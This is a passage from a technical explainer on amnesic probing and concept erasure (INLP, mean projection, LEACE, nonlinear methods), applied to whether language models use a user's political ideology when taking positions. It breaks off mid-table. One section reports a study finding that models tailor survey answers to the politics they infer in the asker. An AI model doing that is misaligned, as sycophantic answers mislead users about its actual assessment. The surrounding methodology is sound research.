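They also tried the reverse test, which they call mnestic probing, by keeping only the directions INLP found and deleting everything else. Accuracy rose faster when they added directions for the right answer than when they added random ones. Results for random directions varied so widely that a single draw could be misleading, so a study of ideology should average over many draws.

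### Restoring the label

INLP can also remove information that merely correlates with the label. Directions that separate left-wing from right-wing texts may also carry topic, region or writing style, and removing any of these could change the output. A control that removes random directions cannot rule this out, because random directions are unlikely to line up with topic, region or style.

In their second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the label by attaching a vector of 32 numbers to each edited activation, with a different vector for each label value. They trained these vectors together with BERT's output layer and kept the rest of the model frozen. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to account for the damage; otherwise, INLP removed other information that the model needed.

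Accuracy rose above the original 94 percent for four of the six properties and reached 92.7 percent for fine part of speech. The exact label and the extra training both help, and together they raised accuracy by three to four points even when nothing was removed. Grammatical role reached only 73.8 percent, which indicates that INLP had removed more than the label. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that recovery after INLP was weakest for grammatical role.

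A full recovery does not prove that INLP left everything else intact. As Elazar and colleagues point out, the erasure may have removed unrelated properties that the model can do without once it has the label. The new training may also teach the output layer to use the label in a way the original model never did.

Control tasks, which check ordinary probes by training them on random labels, do not work well for amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues explain that a probe can only learn random labels by memorising which word has which label, so removing its directions deletes information about which word is which. With politicians' names, this would delete information about who each person is, which could change the output for reasons unrelated to ideology.

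### A procedure for political stance

*Framing the Narrative* found that a stated political identity shifts a model's position. Amnesic probing could test whether that shift depends on information about the user's left–right ideology in the model's activations, for example when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct takes a position on a policy.

In each text, a user would make a statement on one issue and then ask about another. For example, the user might defend gun ownership and then ask whether the model supports a higher minimum wage, which the model would answer with "support" or "oppose". The issues should differ because otherwise the model could respond to the statement's content without inferring the user's ideology. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* trained its probes on contrasting left- and right-leaning statements, and similar pairs would work well here.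 Both statements in a pair should concern the same issue, so that the probe cannot use topic to tell left from right.

The experiment would need many thousands of texts. With fewer texts than the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, a linear probe can usually fit even random training labels perfectly, and INLP would then remove directions that reflect chance patterns in the sample. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 tokens. The experiment should also exclude some political issues from training, to check that the probe has learned ideology and not the vocabulary of particular debates.

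The label would be the political leaning of the user's statement, with the statements split equally between left and right. The model's own answer can't be the label, because removing a direction that separates "support" from "oppose" would change the output whether or not ideology influenced it.

The researcher would train probes at every layer. It is safer to repeat the whole test at each layer than to pick the one with the best probe score, because BERT's most readable layers were not always the ones where removal mattered most. After each erasure, the researcher would train new probes on the later layers to check whether the model has rebuilt the information. If it has, the researcher can also erase it at all subsequent layers, using a projection fitted to each.

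The edit should cover every token from the start of the user's statement to the end of the prompt. If it covered only the last token, attention in later layers could copy ideology from the statement again. The probes should train on activations from all these positions, because the model may store ideology along different directions at different tokens. Editing only the last token of the final layer would be closest to the main BERT experiment, but by then the model may have already used the user's ideology to compute its answer.

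The main task is to choose between the two words. Since neither answer is correct, accuracy is no use as a measure. For each prompt the researcher can instead compute

m = log p(support) − log p(oppose)

and compare the average for left-wing users with the average for right-wing users, before and after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues also measured how much the probabilities of all possible words changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

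D = Σₜ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities of word t before and after the edit. Comparing them would detect changes that leave the chosen word the same. The evaluation should also include questions unrelated to politics, to show whether the edit has damaged the model in general.

INLP would stop when a new probe's accuracy on held-out texts is within one percentage point of 50 percent. Running extra passes to be safe is a bad idea. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) examined 35 passes of INLP on gender and found that most of its effects came after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender. The researcher should still record the output after every pass, since an effect that appears only at the fifth pass would show that the first probe direction was not the one that mattered.

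A probe may do no better than chance across all the texts and still recover information from some of them. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a classifier can no longer predict gender across a whole dataset of biographies but can still predict it among nurses. Likewise, a probe might fail to predict ideology across all issues but still predict it from statements about guns. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by training each new probe on a single, randomly chosen group, such as nurses. For ideology, this would mean training each new probe on statements about one randomly chosen issue, then testing every issue separately in the final check.

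To adapt the first control, the researcher would remove the same number of random directions, repeating this perhaps a hundred times. For the second, they could not attach extra numbers to the residual stream, because the later layers take exactly 4,096. Without any training, they could instead average what the projection removed from the left-wing texts (x − Px) and add that average back to each of them, then do the same for right-wing texts. If the difference between left- and right-wing users returns, the loss of information about the user's leaning is enough to explain why it disappeared.

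## Erasing ideology with mean projection and LEACE

An amnesic test is informative only if the removal changes little besides ideology, because anything else it deletes could also explain a change in the output. INLP often deletes more than necessary, as it did with the noise e in the two-activation model. Mean projection and LEACE use a single step to prevent linear probes from recovering ideology, and they usually preserve much more of the activation.

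### Mean projection

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* proposed mean projection as a replacement for INLP. The method doesn't train a probe. For texts labeled left or right, it takes the average activation of each group, μ(left) and μ(right), and computes the difference:

d = μ(right) − μ(left)

It then removes each activation's component along d:

x′ = x − (d·x/‖d‖²)d

This is the formula for one pass of INLP with d in place of the probe's weight vector. Afterwards the two groups have the same average, because their averages differed only along d.

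In the two-activation model, conservatives average (1, 1) and liberals average (−1, −1), so the difference d is (2, 2). It points the same way as v, the covariance between the activations and ideology. The two directions match for any label with two values. For labels with more values, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed one direction per value. They calculated each direction by taking the average for that value and subtracting the average for all the others.

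### When no linear probe can work

Equal averages may seem like a weak requirement, since two groups with the same average can still differ in many ways. But Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that this is exactly what it takes to defeat linear probes. They showed that these statements are equivalent:

- No linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, whichever convex loss function the researcher chooses.
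- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.

A constant guess is the same prediction for every text, such as the share of right-wing texts in the data. For a convex loss, such as squared error or the loss used in logistic regression, the average loss over several predictions is never lower than the loss at their average.

This property gives half of the proof. Within each class, a linear probe's average loss is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, the probe makes the same prediction for every class at that average, so it can't do better than the best constant guess.

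For the other half, take a logistic probe whose weights are all zero and whose constant predicts p, the share of right-wing texts. The derivative of its expected loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(μ(right) − μ(left))

If the averages differ, this derivative is not zero, so a small change in the weights gives the probe a lower loss than the constant guess.

Belrose and colleagues point out that mean projection therefore also blocks every linear probe. For both methods, the guarantee is exact only for the texts used to compute the averages and covariances. New texts will have slightly different averages, so a probe may do a little better than chance on them.

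### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the averages equal, including setting every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes activations least in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation over all texts. The calculation has five steps:

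1. Subtract the average, μ.
2. Multiply by W, which "whitens" the activations. It rescales them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions at right angles are correlated.
3. Multiply by Q, which keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies in directions correlated with the label.
4. Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

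Whitening accounts for correlations among the numbers in an activation. If one number encodes ideology cleanly, LEACE can use it to calculate how much ideology to subtract from the others.

For a single label, and when the activations' covariance matrix Σ can be inverted, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ)/(w·v)]v

Again, v is the covariance between the activations and the label, and w = Σ⁻¹v is the weight vector of the best least-squares probe. A pass of INLP with this probe both measures and subtracts ideology along w. Mean projection uses v for both steps. LEACE measures along w, which gives the best linear estimate of ideology, and subtracts along v, the direction in which the average activation shifts with ideology.

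In the two-activation model, w is (1, 0), v is (1, 1) and μ is zero. LEACE therefore subtracts x₁(1, 1) = (z, z) from the activation (z, z + e).

| Method | What it subtracts | What remains | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (two passes) | (z, z + e) | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (z + e/2, z + e/2) | (−e/2, e/2) | 2.5 |
| LEACE | (z, z) | (0, e) | 2 |

All three methods erase z completely, but only LEACE preserves e in full. Mean projection halves the noise in x₂ and adds noise to x₁, which had none. The model's output is the same either way, because it is the sign of x₂, and e/2 and e have the same sign. The difference would matter if a later layer depended on the size of x₂ or used x₁ for something else.

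Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit when the researcher knows every test text's label, as with prompts written to sound left- or right-wing. It subtracts the difference between the text's class average and the overall average. In the two-activation model it also leaves (0, e), because x₁ already determines z exactly.

### Continuous scores and separate issues

LEACE also works for continuous scores such as DW-NOMINATE, but Belrose and colleagues extend its guarantee only to least-squares regression. The guarantee also holds for ridge probes like those of Kim and colleagues, because the ridge penalty only pulls the weights towards zero.

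After LEACE erases ideology scores, a classifier might still identify a lawmaker's party. Suppose two Democrats have scores of −0.6 and −0.2, two Republicans have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and one number in the activation is −1, 3, −3 and 1 for these four people, in that order. Its covariance with the scores is zero, so LEACE would have nothing to remove. Yet the Democrats average 1 and the Republicans average −1, so a linear probe could predict party better than chance. The researcher can prevent this by giving LEACE the party as a second label, since the formula accepts several labels at once.

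Extra labels can also help when a probe fails across all texts but still works on a single issue, such as guns. If each issue has equal numbers of left- and right-wing texts, the researcher can create one label per issue, set to 1 for right-wing texts on that issue, −1 for left-wing texts on it and 0 for all other texts. Zero covariance with all the labels means the left and right averages match within every issue.

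LEACE needs more data than mean projection because it requires a covariance matrix as well as averages. For a residual stream with 4,096 numbers, that matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from the 552 people in the study of the 116th Congress. For a single attention head with 128 numbers, the matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, which are easier to estimate.

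### The three methods on BERT

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated their BERT experiment with mean projection and LEACE, using the same two controls as for INLP. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the word probabilities before and after each edit, and how much the activations changed.

The table shows their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Without any edit, its accuracy was 94.1 percent.

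| Property and method | Directions removed | Word accuracy, % | After random removal, % | Divergence | With labels restored, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 7.97 | 87.1 |
| Grammatical role, mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 0.89 | 96.8 |
| Grammatical role, LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 | 0.34 | 96.6 |
| Fine part of speech, INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 6.08 | 92.2 |
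| Fine part of speech, mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 1.63 | 96.8 |
| Fine part of speech, LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 | 1.06 | 96.8 |
| Coarse part of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 1.99 | 96.6 |
| Coarse part of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 0.49 | 96.8 |
| Coarse part of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 0.19 | 96.8 |

All three properties, not just coarse part of speech, passed the random-removal control with mean projection and LEACE. The results suggest that BERT uses grammatical role, though much less than the drop to 8.7 percent under INLP would imply.

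Mean projection and LEACE, the smaller edits, erased the properties about as well. After either edit, a new probe's accuracy was 14 to 17 percent for grammatical role and fine part of speech, compared with 11 and 13 percent for always guessing the most common label. For coarse part of speech, the probe did worse than this baseline.

Both methods also left the activations closer to the originals than INLP did. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between original and edited activations was 0.89 to 0.95 for LEACE and 0.80 to 0.91 for mean projection. For INLP it was 0.31 for grammatical role, 0.37 for fine part of speech and 0.80 for coarse part of speech.

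Mean projection and LEACE also did more specific damage than INLP. Erasing coarse part of speech with either method lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 percentage points. Accuracy on nouns fell by 5 points with mean projection and rose by 1 with LEACE, compared with a fall of 16 with INLP. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 determiners and 117 nouns, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

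LEACE and mean projection remove the same number of directions, but mean projection reduced accuracy more for all three properties, probably because it damaged other information. These figures come from a single run, although the researchers report similar results in other runs. They recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the control tests reveal problems. Class averages are sensitive to outliers, so a few very unusual texts could change the direction that mean projection removes.

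The choice of erasure method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 and had little effect before layer 8, with the largest effect at layer 11.

### Information that linear erasure leaves behind

Linear erasure can leave ideology in a form that a nonlinear probe or a later layer of the model could recover. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for texts about gun rights and −1 for texts about gun control. The second is 1 if the author approves of the policy and −1 if not. Right-wing authors approve of gun rights or disapprove of gun control, so multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for right-wing authors and −1 for left-wing authors.

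If all four combinations are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so linear probes do no better than chance and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But an MLP in the next layer could compute the product and add it to the residual stream, where a linear probe would detect it.

Even a simple threshold can recover information that a logistic probe misses. Suppose one number in the activation is 0 for every right-wing text, 1 for nine in ten left-wing texts and −9 for the rest. Both groups average zero, so a logistic probe trained on this number learns nothing. But if the groups are equally large, labeling a text left-wing whenever the number is above 0.5 is right 95 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

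Something similar may have happened when Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies. They measured the gap between men and women in a classifier's accuracy at identifying their professions. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 0.158. Gender could still affect the classifier's choices, even though linear probes could no longer predict gender from the activations.

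### Erasing at every layer

Later layers may therefore rebuild ideology after it is erased, as BERT's later layers did with part-of-speech information. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited only the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token, because attention to unedited tokens partly undid edits made at earlier layers.

Belrose and colleagues instead erase a property at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the activations entering the first layer, apply it, and run the edited activations through that layer. They repeat these steps for each later layer, fitting LEACE to the output of the layer before it. Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could miss some of the property when applied together.

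INLP is unsuitable for this because it removes dozens of directions at every layer, which reduces a model's output to gibberish. LEACE can also become unstable because it can lengthen some activations, even though its average edit is small. In early experiments, some models' activations grew until the output was no longer a valid number. The fix was to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would have increased the activations' total variance. The blend still blocks linear probes because both edits do.

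They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven open models, fitting the edits on about 4.2 million tokens and testing them on as many again. They measured each model's loss in bits per byte of text, where higher values mean worse predictions. For comparison, they used SAL, which is identical to mean projection when the label has two values.

| Condition | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-30B | Pythia-6.9B | Pythia-12B |
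|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions had almost no effect, which supports the conclusion that these models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. The larger losses under SAL suggest that it damaged more information unrelated to part of speech, so an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

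LEACE probably caused collateral damage too, at least in the larger Pythia models. After scrubbing, both models in the table predicted text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should be able to match that baseline.

Erasing a left–right label would remove only one direction per layer, compared with up to 17 for part of speech, so it might do much less damage. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech that also check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

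### Nonlinear erasure

Concept scrubbing still removes only linear information from the input to each layer. In the gun example, an MLP could compute ideology and use it within the same layer, before the next erasure. Ruling this out would require an eraser that also works against nonlinear probes.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to erase a concept nonlinearly. The researchers removed gender from word vectors using kernels, functions that let a linear method work with nonlinear combinations of the original numbers. For most kernels, this hindered a classifier that used the same kernel with the same settings. A polynomial classifier, for example, fell from over 99 percent accuracy to an average of 59 percent. But a polynomial classifier with different settings still reached 98 percent, and a small neural network reached 97 percent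 whichever kernel the researchers had used for the removal.

The more recent method of Simai and colleagues trains two small neural networks. An encoder turns an activation x into a shorter list of numbers, called a code. A decoder then tries to reconstruct x from the code and the label y. Training minimises

‖x − dec(enc(x), y)‖² + λ·HSIC(enc(x), y)

averaged over the data. HSIC measures statistical dependence, including nonlinear dependence, and is zero only when the code and the label are independent. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can drop it while keeping everything else needed to reconstruct the activation.

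The researchers prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the label, no classifier of any kind can predict the label from the code, and the code retains as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that the label is independent of everything else the activation represents. That assumption is unrealistic for ideology, which correlates with religion, region and the topics people choose to discuss. In a simulation where the assumption failed, the method still erased the label but also lost some of the information that overlapped with it.

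Real training also does not meet the ideal conditions in the proof. After erasure on DeepSeek-LLM-7B activations for short biographies, a nonlinear probe could still predict gender with about 57 percent accuracy, while always guessing "male" would give about 54 percent. A classifier for the person's profession was still 76 percent accurate, compared with roughly 50 to 70 percent for the strongest earlier method at a similar level of gender erasure. The comparison did not include LEACE.

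The method is difficult to use for amnesic probing because the model's later layers cannot take the code as input. A researcher could decode every text with the same label, such as "left", so that the activations no longer distinguish left from right. But the decoder's errors can do more damage than the loss of the label. When Simai and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B's final activations with decoded ones in an experiment on toxic language, the model's output became unusable. Its perplexity, which is higher for text to which the original model assigns lower probability, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the label did similar damage. A longer code reduced perplexity to 10.9.

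Linear erasure is therefore the more practical choice for testing ideology, but the researcher should also train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations. If that probe recovers ideology, a later layer might too. A failed probe doesn't rule this out, since the kernel experiments showed that a different nonlinear probe could still succeed.

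## Which changes in output would show that ideology is used

The erasers used to remove ideology from a model's activations are fitted to differences between speakers, such as left- and right-wing users. If the erasure works, the model should stop answering those speakers differently, and that change would be evidence that it was using ideology. Its answers may not become neutral, because it may still lean the same way with every speaker.

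### Response and default lean

A simple model of stance makes the prediction precise. It is a piece of reasoning rather than a published result, and its assumptions are only roughly true of real language models. Let

s = b·z + c

where s is the position the model takes on an issue, with higher values more liberal. The ideology signalled by the prompt is z, which is 1 for a liberal user and −1 for a conservative one. (These signs are the reverse of those in the two-activation model.) The number b measures how strongly the model responds to the signal, and c is its default lean.

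For two prompts that differ only in the user's ideology, the model's positions are c + b and c − b. Their difference, 2b, is the ideology contrast, and their average is c. If the model uses the erased information, erasure should shrink the contrast towards zero. The average should stay roughly the same, because the eraser removes only what covaries with the ideology label, and a lean that is the same for every user has zero covariance with that label.

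Suppose a model scores 6.5 with liberal users and 4.5 with conservatives on a 7-point scale where 4 is neutral and higher scores are more liberal. If both scores become 5.5 after the erasure, the model still leans liberal but no longer responds to the user's ideology. If they become 5.0 and 3.0, the average is neutral but the gap is still 2 points. A researcher who looked only for neutral output would wrongly conclude that the erasure failed in the first case and worked in the second.

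The prediction about the average also requires a suitable eraser. Assume that the later layers compute s = a·x + k, a linear function of the activation x. LEACE gives liberal and conservative prompts the same average activation and keeps the overall average μ, so the contrast disappears and the average stance doesn't move. Mean projection and INLP, in their basic forms, set the component along each removed direction to zero instead of to its average. If liberal prompts happen to have a component of zero already, the projection moves conservative prompts to the same place, and the model answers everyone as if they were liberal. The contrast still vanishes, but the average rises by b. Subtracting μ before the projection and adding it back afterwards prevents this. For mean projection, the edit becomes

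x′ = x − [d·(x − μ)/‖d‖²]d

where d is, as before, the difference between the group averages.

### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. A model rates its support for a higher minimum wage from 1 to 7, once for a liberal persona (a short description of the user as a liberal) and once for a conservative persona. A researcher then repeats the test after erasing ideology, and again after removing the same number of random directions.

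| Condition | Liberal persona | Conservative persona | Contrast | Average | Fall in contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | |
| Ideology erased | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 | 89% |
| Random directions removed | 5.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6% |

Erasing ideology reduces the contrast by 89 percent (3.2/3.6), compared with 6 percent for the random-direction control. In the model of stance, b falls from 1.8 to 0.2 while c stays at 4.2. If the language model still performs well on unrelated questions, these results are good evidence that its answers depended on the user's ideology.

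Real contrasts are smaller. In *Framing the Narrative*, the gap between answers to users described as liberal and as conservative was 0.83 to 1.48 points on a 5-point scale for the open models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. A 6 percent fall from 0.83 is only 0.05 points, so the test needs many questions on many issues.

The number of separate issues matters more than the number of answers, because answers on the same issue tend to change together. *Framing the Narrative* measured 40 effects of politically slanted wording and premises. All 40 were statistically significant in ordinary paired tests, but only 38 remained so when the analysis allowed for correlation within topics.

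Averages across issues can also hide changes that cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models that look moderate overall often combine strongly liberal positions on some topics with strongly conservative ones on others. An erasure could increase the contrast on guns and reduce it on immigration, leaving the average unchanged. The researcher should therefore report the contrast for each issue as well as the average.

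### Limits of the additive model

Erasing ideology can shift the average score as well as shrink the contrast between personas, because the later layers of a transformer are not linear. Suppose one of these layers responds only to whether the ideology signal is above some threshold. An erasure that gives every prompt the same middle value puts them all on one side of that threshold. In the worked example, both personas might then score 6.0, which would remove the contrast but raise the average from 4.2 to 6.0. A shift in the average is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not use ideology. If the model does use it, a smaller contrast is a safer prediction than a stable average, though some of the contrast could remain if a nonlinear layer recovered ideological information that the eraser had missed.

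A persona may also do more than shift the model's position by a fixed amount. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had models adopt liberal and conservative viewpoints and compared how they represented the 10,000 most common English words. Representations consistent with the persona formed in the second half of the network. If a persona changes what the model associates with "tax" or "freedom", removing a single left–right direction may leave some of the persona's effect.

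Several studies contradict another implication of the additive model, that liberal and conservative signals move the answer by equal amounts in opposite directions from a prompt with no political signal. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested personas on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with an economic left–right scale and a social libertarian–authoritarian one. Right-authoritarian personas moved every model in the intended direction, but left-libertarian personas had mixed effects on the economic answers of smaller models. A researcher working with a 7-billion-parameter model should therefore check that its answers differ clearly between liberal and conservative prompts before trying to erase that difference.

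One possible reason for unequal shifts is that a model already assumes something about a user who has revealed nothing. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models the same survey questions and varied what the asker said about themselves. On 500 questions that strongly divide the US parties, they measured how often a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. For 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

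| Asker | Closer to Democrats, % of questions | Model expects asker to want the Democratic answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| No stated identity | 70–77 | 75 |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 | 87 |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 | 19 |

The models' expectations for an unidentified asker were much closer to their expectations for a progressive than for a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's measured lean partly reflects how it adapts to the person it infers is asking. They caution that a model's report of what an asker wants may not describe the computation behind its answers. A ceiling effect could also explain some of the asymmetry, since answers that are already liberal have little room to become more so.

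If the model assumes an ideology for an unidentified user, its answer to an unmarked prompt is b·z₀ + c rather than c, where z₀ is the assumed ideology. In the expected answers, an unidentified asker falls about 82 percent of the way from the conservative to the progressive, so z₀ is about 0.65. In the worked example, erasure would then lower the answer to an unmarked prompt from about 5.4 to about 4.3. The default lean would shrink because the eraser had removed an assumption about the user. The researcher should therefore test unmarked prompts as a separate condition and estimate c from the midpoint between the two personas.

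However, the direction of the asymmetry differs across studies. In *Framing the Narrative*, wording and premises supporting the side of an issue that liberals favour moved answers 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while those supporting the opposing side moved them only 0.23. The results don't contradict each other, because this experiment changed the question and Törnberg and Schimmel's changed who was asking it. They show that an unmarked prompt is not a reliable midpoint.

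### Measuring the output

The ideology contrast can be calculated from several kinds of output. Both the prompt and the measure affect which meaning of "the model's ideology" it tests.

| Measure | Whose ideology it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities for paired answers | The user's, if the prompt describes one; otherwise the model's default stance | The written answer may differ |
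| Forced-choice survey | The user's or the default stance, as above | Sensitive to wording, answer order and refusals |
| Rated open-ended text | The user's or the default stance; a named person's, if the model writes on their behalf | Depends on the rater |
| Party classification | That of the author or person discussed | Says little about the model's own position |
| Simulated vote | The described voter's; the default stance in a role, if the prompt gives no politics | Often too easy to predict from the label |

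Next-token probabilities fit the additive model best. The log-odds of "support" against "oppose" are the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is a linear function of the final activation apart from a rescaling step.

However, users read a model's written answer, which may not match its first-token probabilities. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six chat models 414 multiple-choice questions about public issues and compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option each model chose in its written answer. The two differed 66 percent of the time for Llama-2-7b-chat, which Kim and colleagues had probed for ideology, and 13 percent of the time for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals accounted for many of the mismatches but not all. Erasing ideology information from a model could therefore shrink the contrast in first-token probabilities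 without changing what users read, so researchers should also have the model write full answers.

The prompt's format can strongly affect a model's answers. When the prompt contained a sample question answered "C", Llama-2-70b-chat's most probable first token was "C" about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt told it to start with a letter. In a political test, a sample answer like this could draw both personas towards the same option and hide a contrast between them.

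### Survey answers and written answers

Forced-choice surveys have biases unrelated to politics. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured options labelled "A". With the options in random order, the answers were close to uniformly random.

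The ideology contrast is partly protected against such biases. If a preference for "no" lowers both personas' scores by half a point, c changes but the contrast does not. This protection requires both personas to see the same wording and order of options, and it fails if the bias is so strong that the model gives the same answer for every persona.

Surveys may not work for base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which base models' answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt to measure their political lean. A test on a base model would need another measure, such as the probabilities the model assigns to liberal and conservative continuations of the same text.

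Even in chat models, survey answers and written answers can disagree. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared multiple-choice and open-ended responses to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test. For the open-ended responses, they asked models to argue for or against each proposition in formats such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in the open-ended one. Mistral-7b-instruct did the same for 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition.

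Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Across ten versions of the multiple-choice prompt, with questions such as "What is your view?" and "What is your opinion?", Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to specific settings. An erasure test that uses a survey therefore supports conclusions only about survey answers, and essays or conversations would need separate tests.

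These disagreements concern the position a model takes, but the effect of a political signal may be more stable. *Framing the Narrative* found that matched multiple-choice and open-ended scores from open models had a correlation of only 0.58 and were on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. Yet slanted wording and slanted premises moved every model in the expected direction in both formats, but by different amounts. Slanted wording had a larger effect on multiple-choice answers in nine of ten models, while slanted premises had a larger effect on open-ended answers in eight. The study collected only multiple-choice answers when it described the user, so it doesn't establish that a user's stated ideology has the same effect on open-ended text.

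Open-ended answers also need to be rated. *Framing the Narrative* used three language models as judges. For the open models' answers, pairs of judges chose the same category (for, against or neutral) in 70 to 78 percent of cases. The median of the three ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on a sample of 200 answers. Estimates of the average effect differed little between judges, but the share of question pairs in which slanted wording reversed the model's position ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent, depending on the judge. An erasure study should therefore rely on the average contrast rather than a count of reversed answers. The judges should not see which persona the model was answering or whether the researcher had edited its activations.

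Refusals can distort the contrast between personas. Röttger and colleagues found that Zephyr and three of the four GPT models they tested gave no valid answers when the prompt didn't require a choice. In *Framing the Narrative*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59 percent of the prompts that described the user, and its failures were more frequent for conservative users. If erasing ideology made a model answer more of the difficult questions, the average for conservative users could change even if the model's positions on the questions it already answered did not. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the contrast using only questions the model answered for both personas, before and after the edit.

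### Party recognition and simulated votes

Party classification, such as Tam's question about which party a tweet's author belongs to, has correct answers, so accuracy is a sensible measure. If accuracy falls after the erasure, the model was using the erased information to recognise the author's party. The fall doesn't show that the model also uses this information when it takes a position of its own.

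This makes party classification useful alongside a stance test. If a researcher erases ideology and the stance contrast stays the same, a sharp fall in party recognition shows that the edit affected information the model uses for something. The null result for stance is then more informative than if neither measure had changed.

In a simulated vote, the model predicts a voter's choice or plays the voter. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked three models whether a liberal or a conservative would choose Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona overwhelmingly chose Biden, whichever way Zhang pushed the activations along the probe directions for lawmakers' ideology. The choice may not depend on those directions, or the word "liberal" in the prompt may make the answer too obvious for the push to change. The log-odds of the two names could show whether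 the model had moved towards Trump without choosing him.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* used simulated roll-call votes, telling models to act as a member of the House of Representatives without giving them a party. Because the prompt signalled no ideology, the votes measure the models' default stance in that role. To compare the effects of different ideologies, a researcher would have to ask for the votes of a Democrat and a Republican, or of two named politicians.

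For named politicians, the signal is a continuous score, and b becomes the slope of the model's answers on that score. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which studied how models represent different kinds of value, similarly measured the correlation between the models' ratings and human ones, and tested whether an edit changed this correlation rather than the average rating. The slope is a better choice for ideology because if an erasure shrank every politician's difference from the average by 89 percent, the slope would fall by the same percentage while the correlation stayed the same.

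Removing a direction once did not give reliable results in that study, so the researchers reversed each activation's component along it. In the worked example, a reversal around the average would swap the scores, giving the liberal persona 2.4 and the conservative persona 6.0. This larger effect is easier to detect, but the edit gives the model the opposite information instead of removing what it had, so it is closer to steering than to erasure.

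### Reading the pattern of results

A single measure is rarely enough, because a smaller contrast between the personas could come from a loss of ideology or from general damage. The table shows the main patterns, with invented scores based on the worked example. Each pair gives the liberal persona's score and then the conservative persona's, which start at 6.0 and 2.4.

| What changes after the erasure | Example | Reading |
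|---|---|---|
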